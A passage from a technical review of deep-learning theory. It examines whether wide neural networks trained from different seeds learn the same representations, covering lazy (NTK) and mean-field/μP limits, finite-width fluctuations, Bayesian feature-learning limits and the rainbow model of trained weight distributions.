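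Geoff Pleiss and John Cunningham made a related argument in *The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks* (2021). Widening an ordinary network also adds capacity, which can hide any harm from the extra width. Pleiss and Cunningham avoided this problem by studying deep Gaussian processes, whose layers are already flexible random functions at a width of 1. As these models widened, they still approached a single Gaussian process with a fixed kernel, and they predicted best at a width of 1 or 2.

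Simon and colleagues apply the objection to the NTK limit. Researchers disagree about how to define feature learning, but all agree that it requires the hidden activations for a given input to change during training, and in this limit they don't. Predictions based on linearised networks also tend to overestimate how many examples a network needs. Simon and colleagues conclude that the NTK limit is probably the wrong infinite-width limit to study.

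### The replies

The main reply to the critics is that fixed features may reduce accuracy less than they suppose. In the accuracy comparisons described earlier, fixed kernels matched or beat fully connected networks on several datasets. Lee and colleagues accept that the comparison depends heavily on the architecture, and regard the reasons as an open question. Good accuracy with a fixed kernel also doesn't establish that the kernels of the networks it matched stayed fixed during training. Those networks may have learned features that were no more useful than the ones they started with.

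Lee and colleagues also suggest that "a surprising number of realistic neural networks" may operate in the lazy regime. Their best example is a residual network with 1,024 channels per layer, trained on all of CIFAR-10, which behaved much like its linearised version. However, they chose learning rates small enough for the theory to apply, so the experiment shows that such a network can operate in the lazy regime, but not whether it does so in ordinary training.

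Lee and colleagues also cite Zhang and colleagues (2019), who took trained networks and replaced the weights of one layer. The networks often kept working when that layer was reset to its own initial weights, but not when it was given new random ones. We would expect this if the layer's weights had barely changed during training and the rest of the network depended on their particular starting values. Lee and colleagues still acknowledge that some layers of modern networks may be far from the linear regime.

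In another reply, Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning a large language model is close to linear in its weights (Malladi and colleagues, 2023; Ren and Sutherland, 2025). But linearity may not explain everything fine-tuned models do. People can combine skills by adding the weight changes from several fine-tunings, a technique called task arithmetic. Favero (2025) argues in *The Physics of Data and Tasks* that task arithmetic does not follow from linear fine-tuning.

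Even when fine-tuning is nearly linear, it starts from pretrained weights. The kernel that stays nearly fixed was therefore learned during pretraining, and the theory of networks with random initial weights does not describe it. Two fine-tuning runs from the same pretrained model also start with identical representations, so their agreement afterwards does not show whether two separate pretraining runs would have learned the same ones.

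## Do representations still converge when wide networks learn features?

Very wide networks can also learn features if the output layer and the learning rates scale with width differently than in the lazy regime. The hidden kernels then change substantially during training. The law of large numbers still applies to them, so runs with different seeds should learn nearly the same kernels. But this argument needs more conditions than in the lazy regime, and the condition on training length is the hardest to meet.

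### Dividing the output by the width

Take a network with one hidden layer of n units and no biases:

f(x) = (1/n) Σⱼ vⱼ φ(uⱼ · x)

Here uⱼ is the vector of incoming weights of unit j, and each vⱼ starts as a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The lazy scaling would divide by √n instead of n. Dividing by n makes the initial output go to zero as n grows.

Under the lazy scaling, shifting each hidden activation by only about 1/√n could raise the output by 1. With the division by n, shifts of size δ in the helpful direction raise the output by only about δ, so each activation has to shift by an amount that doesn't depend on the width. Each weight also has a smaller effect on the output, of order 1/n, so the learning rate has to grow in proportion to n for training to take the same number of steps.

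Mei, Montanari and Nguyen were among those who introduced this scaling, the mean-field scaling, in 2018.

### Units that interact only through averages

Let eₚ = yₚ − f(xₚ) be the error on training input p. With the squared error ½ Σₚ eₚ², a learning rate of n and very small steps, the weights of unit j change at the rates

dvⱼ/dt = Σₚ eₚ φ(uⱼ · xₚ)

duⱼ/dt = Σₚ eₚ vⱼ φ′(uⱼ · xₚ) xₚ

The other units appear in these equations only through the errors. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, turn this into a proof by following training one step at a time:

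1. Before training, the units are independent and the output is an average over them, so it approaches zero at every input. Each error therefore approaches its target, whatever the seed.
2. The first step changes each unit's weights by an amount that depends on that unit's own weights and on the errors. The errors are the same for all units, so the units remain independent draws from a single distribution, although it is now a different one.
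3. The new output is an average over this new distribution. By the law of large numbers it approaches a fixed value, and so do the new errors.
4. The same reasoning applies to the next step, and to any fixed number of steps.

The averaging argument works only if the units remain independent after training. At infinite width they do, because units affect each other only through the network's errors, which are no longer random. The hidden kernel is an average over the units, so it approaches a fixed value that depends on the data and not on the seed.

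One can think of the units as particles, each with a position (v, u). As the width grows, the cloud of particles becomes a smooth density ρ, which obeys the equation for a flowing fluid:

∂ρ/∂t = −div(ρ × velocity)

The two rates above give the velocity at each position. The equation contains no randomness, so the initial density determines the density at every later time.

### An example with an exact answer

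Let φ(u) = u and train on a single input of length 1 with target y. Write hⱼ for the pre-activation of unit j, which also starts as a standard normal number. The rates become dvⱼ/dt = e hⱼ and dhⱼ/dt = e vⱼ, and three averages over the units describe everything of interest:

- f, the average of vⱼhⱼ, which is the output
- P, half the sum of the averages of vⱼ² and hⱼ²
- D, half the difference between the average of hⱼ² and that of vⱼ²

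Differentiating gives dP/dt = 2ef, df/dt = 2eP and dD/dt = 0. Therefore D and P² − f² stay constant during training. If they start at P = p, f = q and D = d, then once the output reaches its target, the kernel entry for the input, which is P + D, equals

d + √(y² + p² − q²)

This is exact at any width. At infinite width p = 1 and d = q = 0, so the kernel entry rises from 1 to √(1 + y²). At finite width p, d and q each vary between runs with variance 1/n, which gives approximately:

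| Stage | Kernel entry at infinite width | Standard deviation between runs, n = 100 | Standard deviation between runs, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 0.14 | 0.014 |
| After training, target 1 | 1.41 | 0.12 | 0.012 |
| After training, target 3 | 3.16 | 0.10 | 0.010 |

At a width of 10,000, training to a target of 1 changes the kernel entry by 0.41, while the entry typically differs by less than 0.02 between two runs. In the lazy example of the previous section, training changed the entry by only 0.0002 at the same width.

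The outputs also agree more closely between runs as the width n grows. For a new input orthogonal to the training input, the standard deviation of the trained output between runs is 1.19/√n, or 0.012 at width 10,000. For the lazy ReLU network, it was 0.96 regardless of width.

When wide networks learn features, the learned kernel depends on the targets, unlike in the lazy limit. For several perpendicular training inputs of length 1, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, show that the kernel grows only in the direction of the target vector. With two inputs, the kernel entry for the pair rises from 0 to 0.37 if both targets are 1, and falls to −0.37 if the targets are 1 and −1. A network that learns digits and one that learns random labels should therefore end up with different kernels.

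### Deep networks and μP

Deep networks have a further difficulty, the n × n weight matrices between hidden layers. Yang and Hu's solution is the maximal update parameterization, or μP, which sets the initial size and the learning rate of each layer's weights separately. The table gives their dependence on width for plain gradient descent, with a fixed input dimension:

| | Standard scaling, learning rate 1/n | NTK (lazy) scaling | μP |
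|---|---|---|---|
| First-layer weights: initial size, learning rate | 1, 1/n | 1, 1 | 1, n |
| Weights between hidden layers | 1/√n, 1/n | 1/√n, 1/n | 1/√n, 1 |
| Output weights | 1/√n, 1/n | 1/√n, 1/n | 1/n, 1/n |
| Initial output | random at any width | random at any width | goes to 0 |
| Change in last hidden activations | order 1/√n | order 1/√n | order 1 |
| Last hidden kernel at infinite width | stays fixed | stays fixed | changes |

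With one hidden layer, μP is the mean-field scaling.

For a weight matrix between hidden layers, one training step adds a multiple of gaᵀ/n, where a is the activation vector from the layer below and g is the gradient signal coming back from the output, scaled to have entries of order 1. When a new activation vector a′ arrives, this update adds a multiple of

(a · a′/n) g

to the next layer's pre-activations. The factor in brackets is a kernel entry, so the law of large numbers applies to it. The initial random matrix still contributes a sum of many independent terms, for which the central limit theorem is the relevant one. Each pre-activation in a trained network therefore has a random part from initialisation and a learned part that depends on the layer below only through averages.

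Yang and Hu also explain why the standard scaling can't learn features at infinite width. A learning rate of order 1/n puts the network in the lazy regime, and a larger one makes the output blow up after one step. They consider all scalings in which sizes and learning rates are powers of the width. They prove that if the output changes during training without blowing up, the network either learns features or reduces to gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but not both. The proof covers tanh and a smooth version of the ReLU, and linear networks can be exceptions. In every feature-learning limit they find, the initial output is zero and the trained output is deterministic.

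They tested the limit on Word2Vec, a method that learns a vector for each word from the words around it. In the feature-learning limit, the vectors for American cities separated from those for states, whereas in the NTK limit the vectors were essentially random. As finite networks got wider, their performance on word analogies got closer to that of the feature-learning limit.

*Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends these limits to adaptive optimisers such as Adam and to general architectures.

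### Kernels that follow their own equations

Bordelon and Pehlevan reach the same limit with dynamical mean-field theory, a method from statistical physics. They describe training entirely through kernels that compare two inputs at two times. For each layer, S is the average over units of the activation for input p at time t multiplied by the activation for input q at time s. A second kernel, G, does the same for the gradient signals. In the limit, the pre-activation of one unit for input p is

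hₚ(t) = rₚ(t) + γ₀ ∫₀ᵗ Σ_q [A_pq(t, s) + e_q(s) S_pq(t, s)] g_q(s) ds

where S belongs to the layer below, g_q is the gradient signal that the unit receives for input q, and γ₀ sets the strength of feature learning. The first term comes from the initial weights and is a Gaussian random function with covariance S. The integral is everything that training has added. With γ₀ = 0 only the first term remains, and the network is back in the lazy regime.

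The term A accounts for the correlation between activations and gradients, which arises because backpropagation uses the same weight matrix as the forward pass. Predictions made without A work near the lazy regime but fail when feature learning is strong.

In this equation, only the individual units are random. The kernels, the errors and A are averages over units, so they are the same in any two infinitely wide runs. To compute these averages, Bordelon and Pehlevan guess the kernels, simulate many independent units, average over them to get new kernels, and repeat until the kernels stop changing.

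They compared the solution with tanh networks with three hidden layers, trained on ten CIFAR-10 images. At widths of about 500 and above, the cosine similarity between predicted and measured kernels was close to 1. Ten images is a very small training set, and the computation needed to solve the equations grows with the cube of the number of images times the cube of the number of steps. The derivation uses physicists' methods and is not a full proof, but it gives the same limit as Yang and Hu's theorem.

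### How fast the differences shrink

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, calculate that at large but finite width, kernels and outputs vary between seeds with a variance of order 1/n, so two runs typically differ by order 1/√n. Averages over many seeds also differ from the infinite-width values, by order 1/n. In the exact example with a target of 1, the final kernel entry has variance 1.5/n, and its average is about 0.18/n below the infinite-width value. All runs of the same width share this error in the average, so it contributes to differences between widths but not between seeds.

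Feature learning can reduce the variation between runs relative to the size of the kernel they learn. In the example, at width 10,000, the standard deviation across runs fell from 1.4% of the kernel entry before training to 0.3% after training to a target of 3. Bordelon and Pehlevan find the same tendency in tanh networks with one hidden layer and in deep linear networks. In the deep linear networks, the variance accumulates from layer to layer, and stronger feature learning can increase it, but the kernel grows even more.

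More data has the opposite effect, because the error on each training example has its own random deviation. In a two-layer linear network with n hidden units and m training inputs at right angles to each other, these deviations add a variance of order m/n to the training error. The leading-order calculation breaks down when m is comparable to n. This is a limitation because training sets usually have far more examples than a layer has units, though real inputs are also much more similar to each other than inputs at right angles are.

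The calculation worked only partly for convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. When Bordelon and Pehlevan compared networks at equal training accuracy, the outputs of wider networks varied less between seeds. But narrow networks learned more slowly, even when the outputs of eight seeds were averaged, and below about 100 channels the effect of width on learning speed no longer followed the 1/n rule. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) adds that, at a fixed width, finite-width effects beyond the leading order can accumulate late in training.

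### Carrying uncertainty from small networks to large ones

If networks of different widths approach the same learned kernel, a quantity that depends on the kernel can be computed on a small network and used on a large one. *σTransfer* (Bergna, Ruiz Mazo and colleagues, 2026) does this for the Laplace approximation, which estimates a trained network's uncertainty by placing a normal distribution around its weights. The approximation needs a setting called the prior precision, and finding a good value usually means trying many on the full network.

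The setting doesn't transfer under μP alone, because the usual prior is the same for all weights and its effect on the output can grow with width. Bergna and colleagues rescale the prior separately for each layer and linearise the network around its trained weights. They prove that the output covariance under this prior converges as width grows, for ReLU networks after a fixed number of μP training steps.

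On MNIST, they chose the precision at width 128 and used it at width 4,096. This was about 5,000 times faster than searching at the full width, and it raised the average negative log-likelihood on test images by only 0.002. When they chose the precision on a public language model with 1 billion parameters and used it on one with 7 billion, the negative log-likelihood rose by less than 0.0001 on average over ten tasks. These results fit the idea of a shared learned kernel, but they are indirect evidence for it, because the precision can also transfer well if the score hardly changes near the best value.

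### What the runs must have in common

The limiting equations depend on the architecture, the training data, the learning rate and the distribution of the initial weights, so two runs approach the same kernels only if they share all of these. The kernels also depend on the scale of the output, which γ₀ controls. In the exact example with target 1, the final kernel entry is √(1 + γ₀²), which is 1.41 for γ₀ = 1 and 2.24 for γ₀ = 2. Making the networks wider would bring each run closer to the value for its own γ₀.

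Convergence also depends on the order of the training data. Yang and Hu's limit is deterministic for a given sequence of training examples. But the seed usually shuffles the data too, so two runs with different seeds produce different sequences of errors and approach different limits. Small learning rates or large batches reduce this difference, because many examples then contribute before the weights have moved far.

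Training time must also stay fixed as the width grows. Otherwise, the small differences between wide runs may become large.

### Saddle points and long training

*Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time* (Glasgow, Wu and Bruna, 2025) compares each unit of a finite network with a partner that starts from the same weights but trains as if the network were infinitely wide. Having only n units adds an error of order 1/√n to the gap between the two. Interactions between units tend to shrink the gap, but it grows when a unit passes through a region where the loss curves downwards, as it does near a saddle point.

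Without further information, we have to assume that the gap grows exponentially throughout training. Suppose it is eᵗ/√n after time t for a network of width n. Keeping it below 0.1 then requires a width of about 2 million at t = 5 and 49 billion at t = 10. Earlier theorems had this form, so they were only useful for short training times. This is a serious limitation because networks can spend a long time near a saddle point before they learn a useful feature.

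The exponential bound is often far too pessimistic. Glasgow and colleagues study targets that depend on the input through a single hidden direction, which is hard to find because the units at first receive almost no signal about it. In a simplified version, a unit's alignment with that direction, w, grows at the rate w³. In 100 dimensions, w typically starts near 0.1 and takes about 50 units of time to reach 1. A small deviation in w grows at a relative rate of 3w², which rises from 0.03 at the start to 3 at the end. Over the whole run the deviation grows by a factor of 1,000, whereas a bound that used the rate 3 throughout would allow a factor of more than 10⁶⁴.

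Their proof uses a similar link between how fast a unit moves and how fast its deviation grows. It shows that, for such targets, a width polynomial in the input dimension is enough for a finite network to stay close to the infinite-width network until it has learned the direction. The result also requires other conditions, including a loss that curves upwards around the solution.

Glasgow and Bruna (2026), in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, remove the time limit in some cases. The errors drive the motion of the units, so the amplification weakens as the loss falls. If the infinite-width network's loss L(t) falls fast enough for the integral of √L(t) over all time to be finite, the total amplification is also finite. A loss that falls faster than 1/t² satisfies this condition. The finite network's outputs then stay close to the infinite network's however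 long training continues. The theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer, and it applies to their outputs, not their kernels.

### Several solutions that fit equally well

Many different sets of features may fit the same data. This alone doesn't make infinitely wide runs learn different features, because they all start from the same distribution and follow the same equations to the same solution. But it can make finite runs learn different features if their common path leads to a point from which several solutions are equally easy to reach.

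A toy equation illustrates the problem. Suppose z changes at the rate z − z³, where z = 1 and z = −1 stand for two equally good solutions. At infinite width, z starts at exactly 0 and stays there. At width n, it starts at a random positive or negative value about 1/√n in size, and ends at 1 in half of the runs and at −1 in the other half. Greater width delays this split but doesn't prevent it. z takes a time of about 4.6 to leave the starting point at width 10,000, and about 9.2 at width 100 million.

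Whether ordinary training contains many such forks is an empirical question, and theory gives only limited reason to expect few. Glasgow and Bruna point out that most earlier results that hold for all training times assume a single stable solution. For one hidden layer, the loss is a convex function of the distribution of units, so a mixture of two perfect solutions is also perfect. This convexity doesn't guarantee a unique solution, and deep networks don't have it.

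### Bayesian limits that learn features

A fixed amount of data can't change the hidden kernels in the Gaussian process limit. As one remedy, Aitchison and colleagues proposed raising the likelihood to a power proportional to the width, which amounts to observing the same data more times as the network gets wider.

Consider a linear network with one hidden layer and the ordinary lazy scaling, and observe an output y at one input of length 1. The kernel entry V is an average of n squared normal numbers, so its prior density is roughly exp(−n(V − ln V)/2). Given V, the output is normal with variance V. Raising its density to the power n gives exp(−n(ln V + y²/V)/2), up to a constant. The logarithms cancel in the product, which leaves

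exp(−n(V + y²/V)/2)

As n grows, this density concentrates where V + y²/V is smallest, at V = |y|. For y = 3, the kernel entry moves from its prior value of 1 to 3, the geometric mean of 1 and the squared target, 9. Its variance between posterior draws is about 3/n, so separate draws agree on a kernel that the data have changed. If the exponent had two equally low minima, however, different draws could end up near different minima.

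Another approach increases the number of training examples in proportion to the width. The evidence then also grows with the width, so it can change the kernel along particular directions, such as the direction of the targets. But separate runs agree less. In the earlier calculation for untrained networks, two runs had a CKA of only 0.5 when there were as many orthogonal inputs as units, and a proportional limit keeps the ratio of inputs to units fixed.

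Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, divide the output by n and weight the loss in proportion to n. They ask which targets such a network can learn from a number of examples that grows only polynomially with the input dimension. The lazy limit needs more than polynomially many examples to learn some targets that small networks can compute, such as parity (whether the number of ones among certain input bits is odd or even). Vaintrob and Hänni prove that the mean-field limit learns exactly the targets that polynomial-size networks can represent, up to small errors.

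Part of the proof turns an infinitely wide solution into a small network. A few directions in each layer contain what the network has learned from the data, and sampling a limited number of units preserves them. The proof replaces everything else with new random noise from the prior, which barely changes the output at any input. The converse starts from a small network and replaces each unit with many slightly noisy copies.

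The theorem assumes binary inputs, bounded nonlinearities and a fixed depth, and the exponents in its bounds depend on the depth. It concerns Bayesian inference and doesn't show that gradient descent would find these solutions. It matters for shared representations mainly because it shows that unlimited width gives no extra power to learn, so finite networks could also use the features in the limit. Two posterior draws could still fit the target with different kernels.

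### Which features the runs share

The equations for the learned kernels rarely reveal in advance which features a network will find. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, get an explicit answer by assuming very small initial weights, with later layers much smaller than earlier ones. The layers then learn one after another, and the units within a layer barely influence each other. Let z(x) be the representation in the layer below, and define the matrix

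C = (1/m) Σₚ yₚ z(xₚ) z(xₚ)ᵀ

Apart from a simpler term for linear correlation with the target, the incoming weights of unit i evolve approximately as

wᵢ(t) ≈ exp(cᵢCt) wᵢ(0)

where cᵢ is a random number that differs between units and can have either sign. Training therefore amplifies the eigenvectors of C with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value.

For example, let the inputs x₁ and x₂ each be 1 or −1, and let the target be their product. Neither input correlates with the target on its own. Over the four possible inputs, C has zeros on its diagonal and ones elsewhere, so its eigenvectors point along x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, with eigenvalues 1 and −1. Every run amplifies both directions. They grow equally fast because their eigenvalues have the same magnitude, so a run doesn't end up with only one of them. The next layer can then compute the target easily, because |x₁ + x₂| is 2 when the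 target is 1 and 0 when it is −1.

Dandi and colleagues prove that the selected features converge to fixed functions of the input as the layer below widens. These functions depend on the data and the limiting kernel, and the seed affects only how each unit mixes them. A procedure that applies this rule layer by layer had a lower test error than layerwise gradient descent at telling animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 when data were scarce and training was short. The approximation behind the rule holds only early in each layer's training, but Dandi and colleagues hypothesize that the rule also describes how deep networks learn more generally.

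## Can trained weights be treated as random draws from a shared distribution?

The final weights of a network are hard to derive from the equations of gradient descent when the network is deep and the training run is long. Guth and colleagues instead make an assumption about the trained weights. In their rainbow model, the weight vectors of the units in a layer are independent draws from a learned distribution that is the same in every run apart from a rotation. If this assumption holds, the averaging argument for untrained networks also works for trained ones.

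### From one layer to the next

Training changes the weight vectors of the n units in the first hidden layer, so they no longer follow their initial distribution. If they are now independent draws from another distribution, π₁, which depends on the training data, the averaging argument still applies. The layer's kernel then converges to a fixed value as n grows, and each run's activations are approximately a random rotation of one fixed feature vector, φ₁(x).

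The second layer is harder because each of its weights applies to a particular unit in the first. Suppose that in run A the first unit responds to edges and the second to colour, while in run B it is the other way round. A second-layer unit that responds only to colour has the weights (0, 1) in A and (1, 0) in B. If both runs drew their second-layer weights from the same distribution, and that distribution tended to give the second unit larger weights, the second layer would respond mostly to colour in A and mostly to edges in B.

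The rainbow model therefore assumes that the weights rotate with the activations. If a rotation Q takes the activations a(x) of run A to those of run B, then a weight vector w in A has the same effect as Qw in B, as with the output weights earlier. In each run, the second-layer weights are independent draws from a shared distribution π₂, rotated to fit that run's first layer. The second layer's kernel is then also an average over independent draws, and the responses have the same distribution in both runs, so the kernel converges to the same limit in both. The second-layer activations therefore agree up to a new rotation, and the same argument applies to the third layer.

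Gradient descent gives some reason to expect this. Each training step adds a combination of activation vectors from the layer below to a unit's weight vector, so rotating those activation vectors also rotates everything that training adds. The initial weights are independent normal draws, and rotation doesn't change their distribution. But the two runs would also have to combine the activation vectors in matching ways, and Guth and colleagues consider it an open problem whether training preserves the alignment.

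### How fast the runs converge

The first theorem in the rainbow paper covers a single layer. Besides the conditions on the weights and the nonlinearity mentioned earlier, it needs inputs with a finite average squared length. Then

average squared kernel error ≤ c/n

where the average is over runs and pairs of inputs.

The error in the activations, after the best rotation, depends on how the variance of φ₁(x) is spread over its principal directions. Suppose the variance along the m-th direction falls at least as fast as 1/m^α, for some α above 1. Then

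average squared activation error ≤ c/n^η, with η = (α − 1)/(2(2α − 1))

For α = 2 this gives η = 1/6, so the width has to grow 64-fold to halve the bound. The exponent η is always below 1/4 and goes to 0 as α approaches 1. Guth and colleagues think it might be possible to double the exponent. But some of the slowness is unavoidable, because n units can represent at most n directions, and φ₁(x) may have infinitely many. When the variances fall slowly, the missing directions contain a large share of the total variance.

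The second theorem extends this to deep networks. Let nⱼ be the width of layer j and ηⱼ its exponent. The root mean square activation error in layer j is at most a constant times

εⱼ = n₁^(−η₁/2) + … + nⱼ^(−ηⱼ/2)

and the root mean square kernel error is at most a constant times εⱼ₋₁ + 1/√nⱼ. Each layer adds its own term, so the errors vanish as the layers widen, whatever their relative widths. The output converges as well, because the model uses one fixed set of output weights and rotates it to fit the last hidden layer. All sufficiently wide rainbow networks with the same distributions therefore compute nearly the same function.

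The hidden layers of an untrained network are a special case where every weight distribution is normal with identity covariance (in the rainbow paper's scaling, which includes the division by width in the activations). The alignment then has no effect, and the weights in different layers are independent. In this case, the theorem gives the convergence of hidden kernels already derived for random networks, but it doesn't cover the network's output, which stays random.

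### How a learned covariance changes the kernel

In the Gaussian version of the model, all the distributions are normal with mean zero, so a covariance matrix C for each layer describes the hidden weights completely. We can write a weight vector as C^(1/2)g, where the entries of g are independent standard normal numbers. Statisticians call g white and C^(1/2)g coloured, which is presumably where the rainbow comes from. Since

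C^(1/2)g · a = g · C^(1/2)a

a trained layer acts like an untrained one that receives stretched activations.

For example, the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, and an untrained layer of ReLU units gives them a correlation of 0.318, as before. If training raises the variance of the first weight to 3 and leaves the second at 1, the stretched inputs are (√3, 1) and (√3, −1). Their correlation is 0.5, which the layer raises to 0.61. If training instead raises the variance of the second weight to 3 and leaves the first at 1, the stretched inputs have correlation −0.5, which the layer raises to 0.11. The covariance therefore determines which differences between inputs the layer emphasises.

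### Do the activations converge in trained networks?

Guth and colleagues ran most of their experiments on scattering networks, which are convolutional networks with fixed wavelet filters for spatial patterns, so training changes only how they mix channels. Their version with seven hidden layers reached 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about the same as an ordinary residual network with 20 layers. They also trained the residual network ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

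They multiplied the widths of all layers by a common factor, which they varied over a 64-fold range. They used a network with eight times the standard width to approximate the infinitely wide one. They found the rotation that best aligned the two representations on the training images, then measured the remaining squared error on test images, divided by the squared length of the reference activations. If the two representations have the same overall scale, this error is 0 for a perfect match and 2 for no overlap.

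In the scattering networks, the error fell with width in every layer. The theorem guarantees less than this, because the variances of the activations fell roughly like 1/m, a rate of decay for which the exponent η is close to zero. In ResNet-18, the error fell in most layers, but more slowly in the last few, where it was still around 1 at the largest width. Guth and colleagues expect still wider networks to reduce this error, but that is an extrapolation.

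The rainbow assumption implies that the activations converge, but observing this convergence doesn't establish the assumption. The activations of untrained networks also converge. Examining the weights themselves is a more direct test.

### Do the runs share weight covariances?

Averaging wwᵀ over a layer's units, where w is a unit's weight vector, gives an estimate of the layer's covariance. Guth and colleagues rotated each run's covariance using the alignment of the previous layer's activations before comparing runs. The computations take a lot of compute, so they used scattering networks with only three hidden layers, which reached 84% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at large width.

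Random sampling makes these estimates noisy. If the true covariance is the identity, its eigenvalues are all 1, but the eigenvalues estimated from a layer with as many units as weights per unit range from about 0 to 4. Pooling ten such layers narrows the range to about 0.47 to 1.73. The Marchenko–Pastur distribution describes this spread.

The largest eigenvalues of the trained layers fell off exponentially, and the rest formed a tail that fitted the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. Pooling more runs flattened the tail but left the large eigenvalues in place. We would expect this if the runs share their learned directions and the rest is noise from initialisation. In the second layer, which had a width of 128, about 30 directions were enough to preserve the network's accuracy.

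The covariances also converged as width increased. Guth and colleagues pooled ten runs at each width to estimate the covariance, then compared it with the covariance from ten runs at 32 times the standard width. The distance between the two fell as a power of the width. This distance is the largest eigenvalue of the difference divided by the largest eigenvalue of the covariance, so it depends much more on the learned directions than on the tail of the spectrum.

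Much of what the runs share doesn't depend on the labels. In the seven-layer networks, the principal directions of the incoming activations captured nearly as much of the weight variance as the best possible choice of directions. The approximation was worse in deeper layers, where the labels had more influence.

Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, compared two CIFAR-10 runs of a more ordinary convolutional network with fixed spatial filters. The leading directions of the second-layer covariances matched only after the activations were aligned. Almost all of the accuracy came from directions that matched. For broader comparisons, they corrected for sampling noise by setting to zero every eigenvalue that a random matrix could have produced. When the number of units equals the number of weights per unit, this removes every eigenvalue below 4.

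### Can new random weights replace the trained ones?

If the covariances contain what the network has learned, it should be possible to throw away the trained weights and draw new ones. Guth and colleagues tried this with the seven-layer scattering networks. They estimated the covariances from a single trained network and drew a new first layer. Next, they computed the rotation between the new activations and the trained ones, rotated the second layer's covariance to match, drew the second layer, and continued upwards. At the largest width, the results on CIFAR-10 were:

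| Network | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained | 92% |
| Sampled, with the trained output weights rotated to fit | 85% |
| Sampled, with new output weights trained | 89% |

The sampled networks contained none of the trained hidden weights, so the covariances were enough to recover most of the accuracy. The accuracy gap between the sampled and trained networks was larger at smaller widths. For comparison, most methods with fixed convolutional kernels get less than 83%. But Guth and colleagues also cite an untrained kernel by Shankar and colleagues (2020) that reaches 90%, so some architectures can reach 89% without learned features.

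They also tested whether the weights look normally distributed after dividing out the learned covariance. In layers 2, 4 and 6, only 2%, 4% and 8% of the eigenvalues then lay outside the Marchenko–Pastur range, compared with more than 25% in layer 6 before the division. This is a weak test of normality, because independent weights of plus or minus 1 would also pass it.

The Gaussian model failed for scattering networks trained on ImageNet, at least at the widths used in practice. Individual units in these networks sometimes specialise in recognisable kinds of object, and a single normal distribution has no separate groups of units to represent them. The model also needs the scattering networks' fixed wavelets, because ordinary convolutional networks learn filters for particular orientations and frequencies, which a single normal distribution cannot produce. Guth and colleagues suggest trying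 mixtures of normal distributions.

### Later work on rainbow networks

The sampling experiment has not carried over well to ordinary deep networks. According to *Learning Stochastic Rainbow Networks*, White and colleagues (2024) failed to replicate it in ResNet-18. The paper instead trains the distributions directly, drawing new weights for all intermediate layers at every training step and aligning the features layer by layer. This worked in deeper networks, which outperformed shallow ones at large widths, and low-rank covariances gave nearly the same accuracy as full ones. Deep rainbow networks can therefore perform well when trained as such, but ordinary training might still produce a different kind of weights.

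*Learning and Aligning Structured Random Feature Networks* also treats the covariances as the quantities to learn, with separate ones for spatial patterns and for channels. The resulting networks had far fewer trainable parameters than conventional ones but performed comparably. The channel covariances mattered most, and classification required aligning both the weights and the activations, as expected under the rainbow model.

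Schröder, Dmitriev and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Learning with Deep Structured (Random) Features*, derived a formula for the test error of a new output layer on top of a Gaussian rainbow network. The formula applies when the input dimension, the widths and the number of examples are all large and comparable. It depends on the covariance of the activations, which they calculate layer by layer with a recursion. They proved the recursion for two layers and conjecture that it holds for more.

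The formula also matched some trained networks with three layers, including one that learned to tell odd from even MNIST digits. But Schröder and colleagues say that the trained networks their recursion describes are in the lazy regime, where the hidden layers act almost like a linear map with added noise. The agreement is therefore little evidence about networks that learn features strongly. They also note that the rainbow framework describes only some neural networks.

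### Stretching the initial weights

Guth and colleagues studied how training produces the final distribution in the seven-layer scattering network. For each principal direction of the final covariance, they tracked the vector formed by the components of all 512 units in one layer along that direction. The vector grew during training but hardly changed direction, so a unit whose component started twice as large as another's ended with one roughly twice as large.

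The trained weights are therefore approximately the initial weights, stretched along a few learned directions. Dividing out the learned covariance nearly recovers the initial weights, and each run's rotation comes from its seed. This would explain why the Gaussian model works here, since stretching independent normal draws leaves them independent and normal. The low-degree filtering theory of Dandi and colleagues also predicts growth along a few directions, although at a different rate for each unit.

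### What matching covariances leave open

Two layers can have the same weight covariance and different kernels. Take the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) and ReLU units with two weights each. If the weights are independent standard normal numbers, the kernel gives the inputs a correlation of 0.318. If the weights are independent and equally likely to be 1 or -1, the covariance is still the identity, but the correlation is 0.5. The difference shrinks when many weights contribute similarly to a unit's response to each input, because the sum of their contributions is then close to normal in both cases.

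Matching covariances also don't establish that the units are independent. If every unit in a layer had an exact duplicate, the expected covariance would be the same, but the kernel would vary between runs as much as in a layer of half the width. Stronger dependence could prevent the kernel from converging at all. The symmetry of training only guarantees that the units are exchangeable. They would be exchangeable but not independent if, for example, a coin flip selected one of two distributions for all the units in a run. The convergence of the covariances makes this unlikely in the three-layer scattering networks, unless the two distributions had the same covariance.

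Guth and colleagues cite theoretical results for and against independence. For one hidden layer, Sirignano and Spiliopoulos found that the trained units are independent after any fixed training time, in line with the argument in the previous section. But work by Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden suggests that this fails when training continues indefinitely, because the trained units approximate the target more accurately than independent draws could. Their errors would have to offset one another, which makes the units dependent. Convergence can still hold in this case, because the second theorem can be extended to dependent units, provided that the distribution of weights within each run still approaches the shared one.

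More basically, the rainbow model takes the shared distribution as given. Researchers have to estimate it from trained networks, so the model can't predict whether all runs on a new task or architecture will reach the same distribution. Simon and colleagues, including Guth, accept assumptions about weights for now but want a theory that eventually explains them from first principles.

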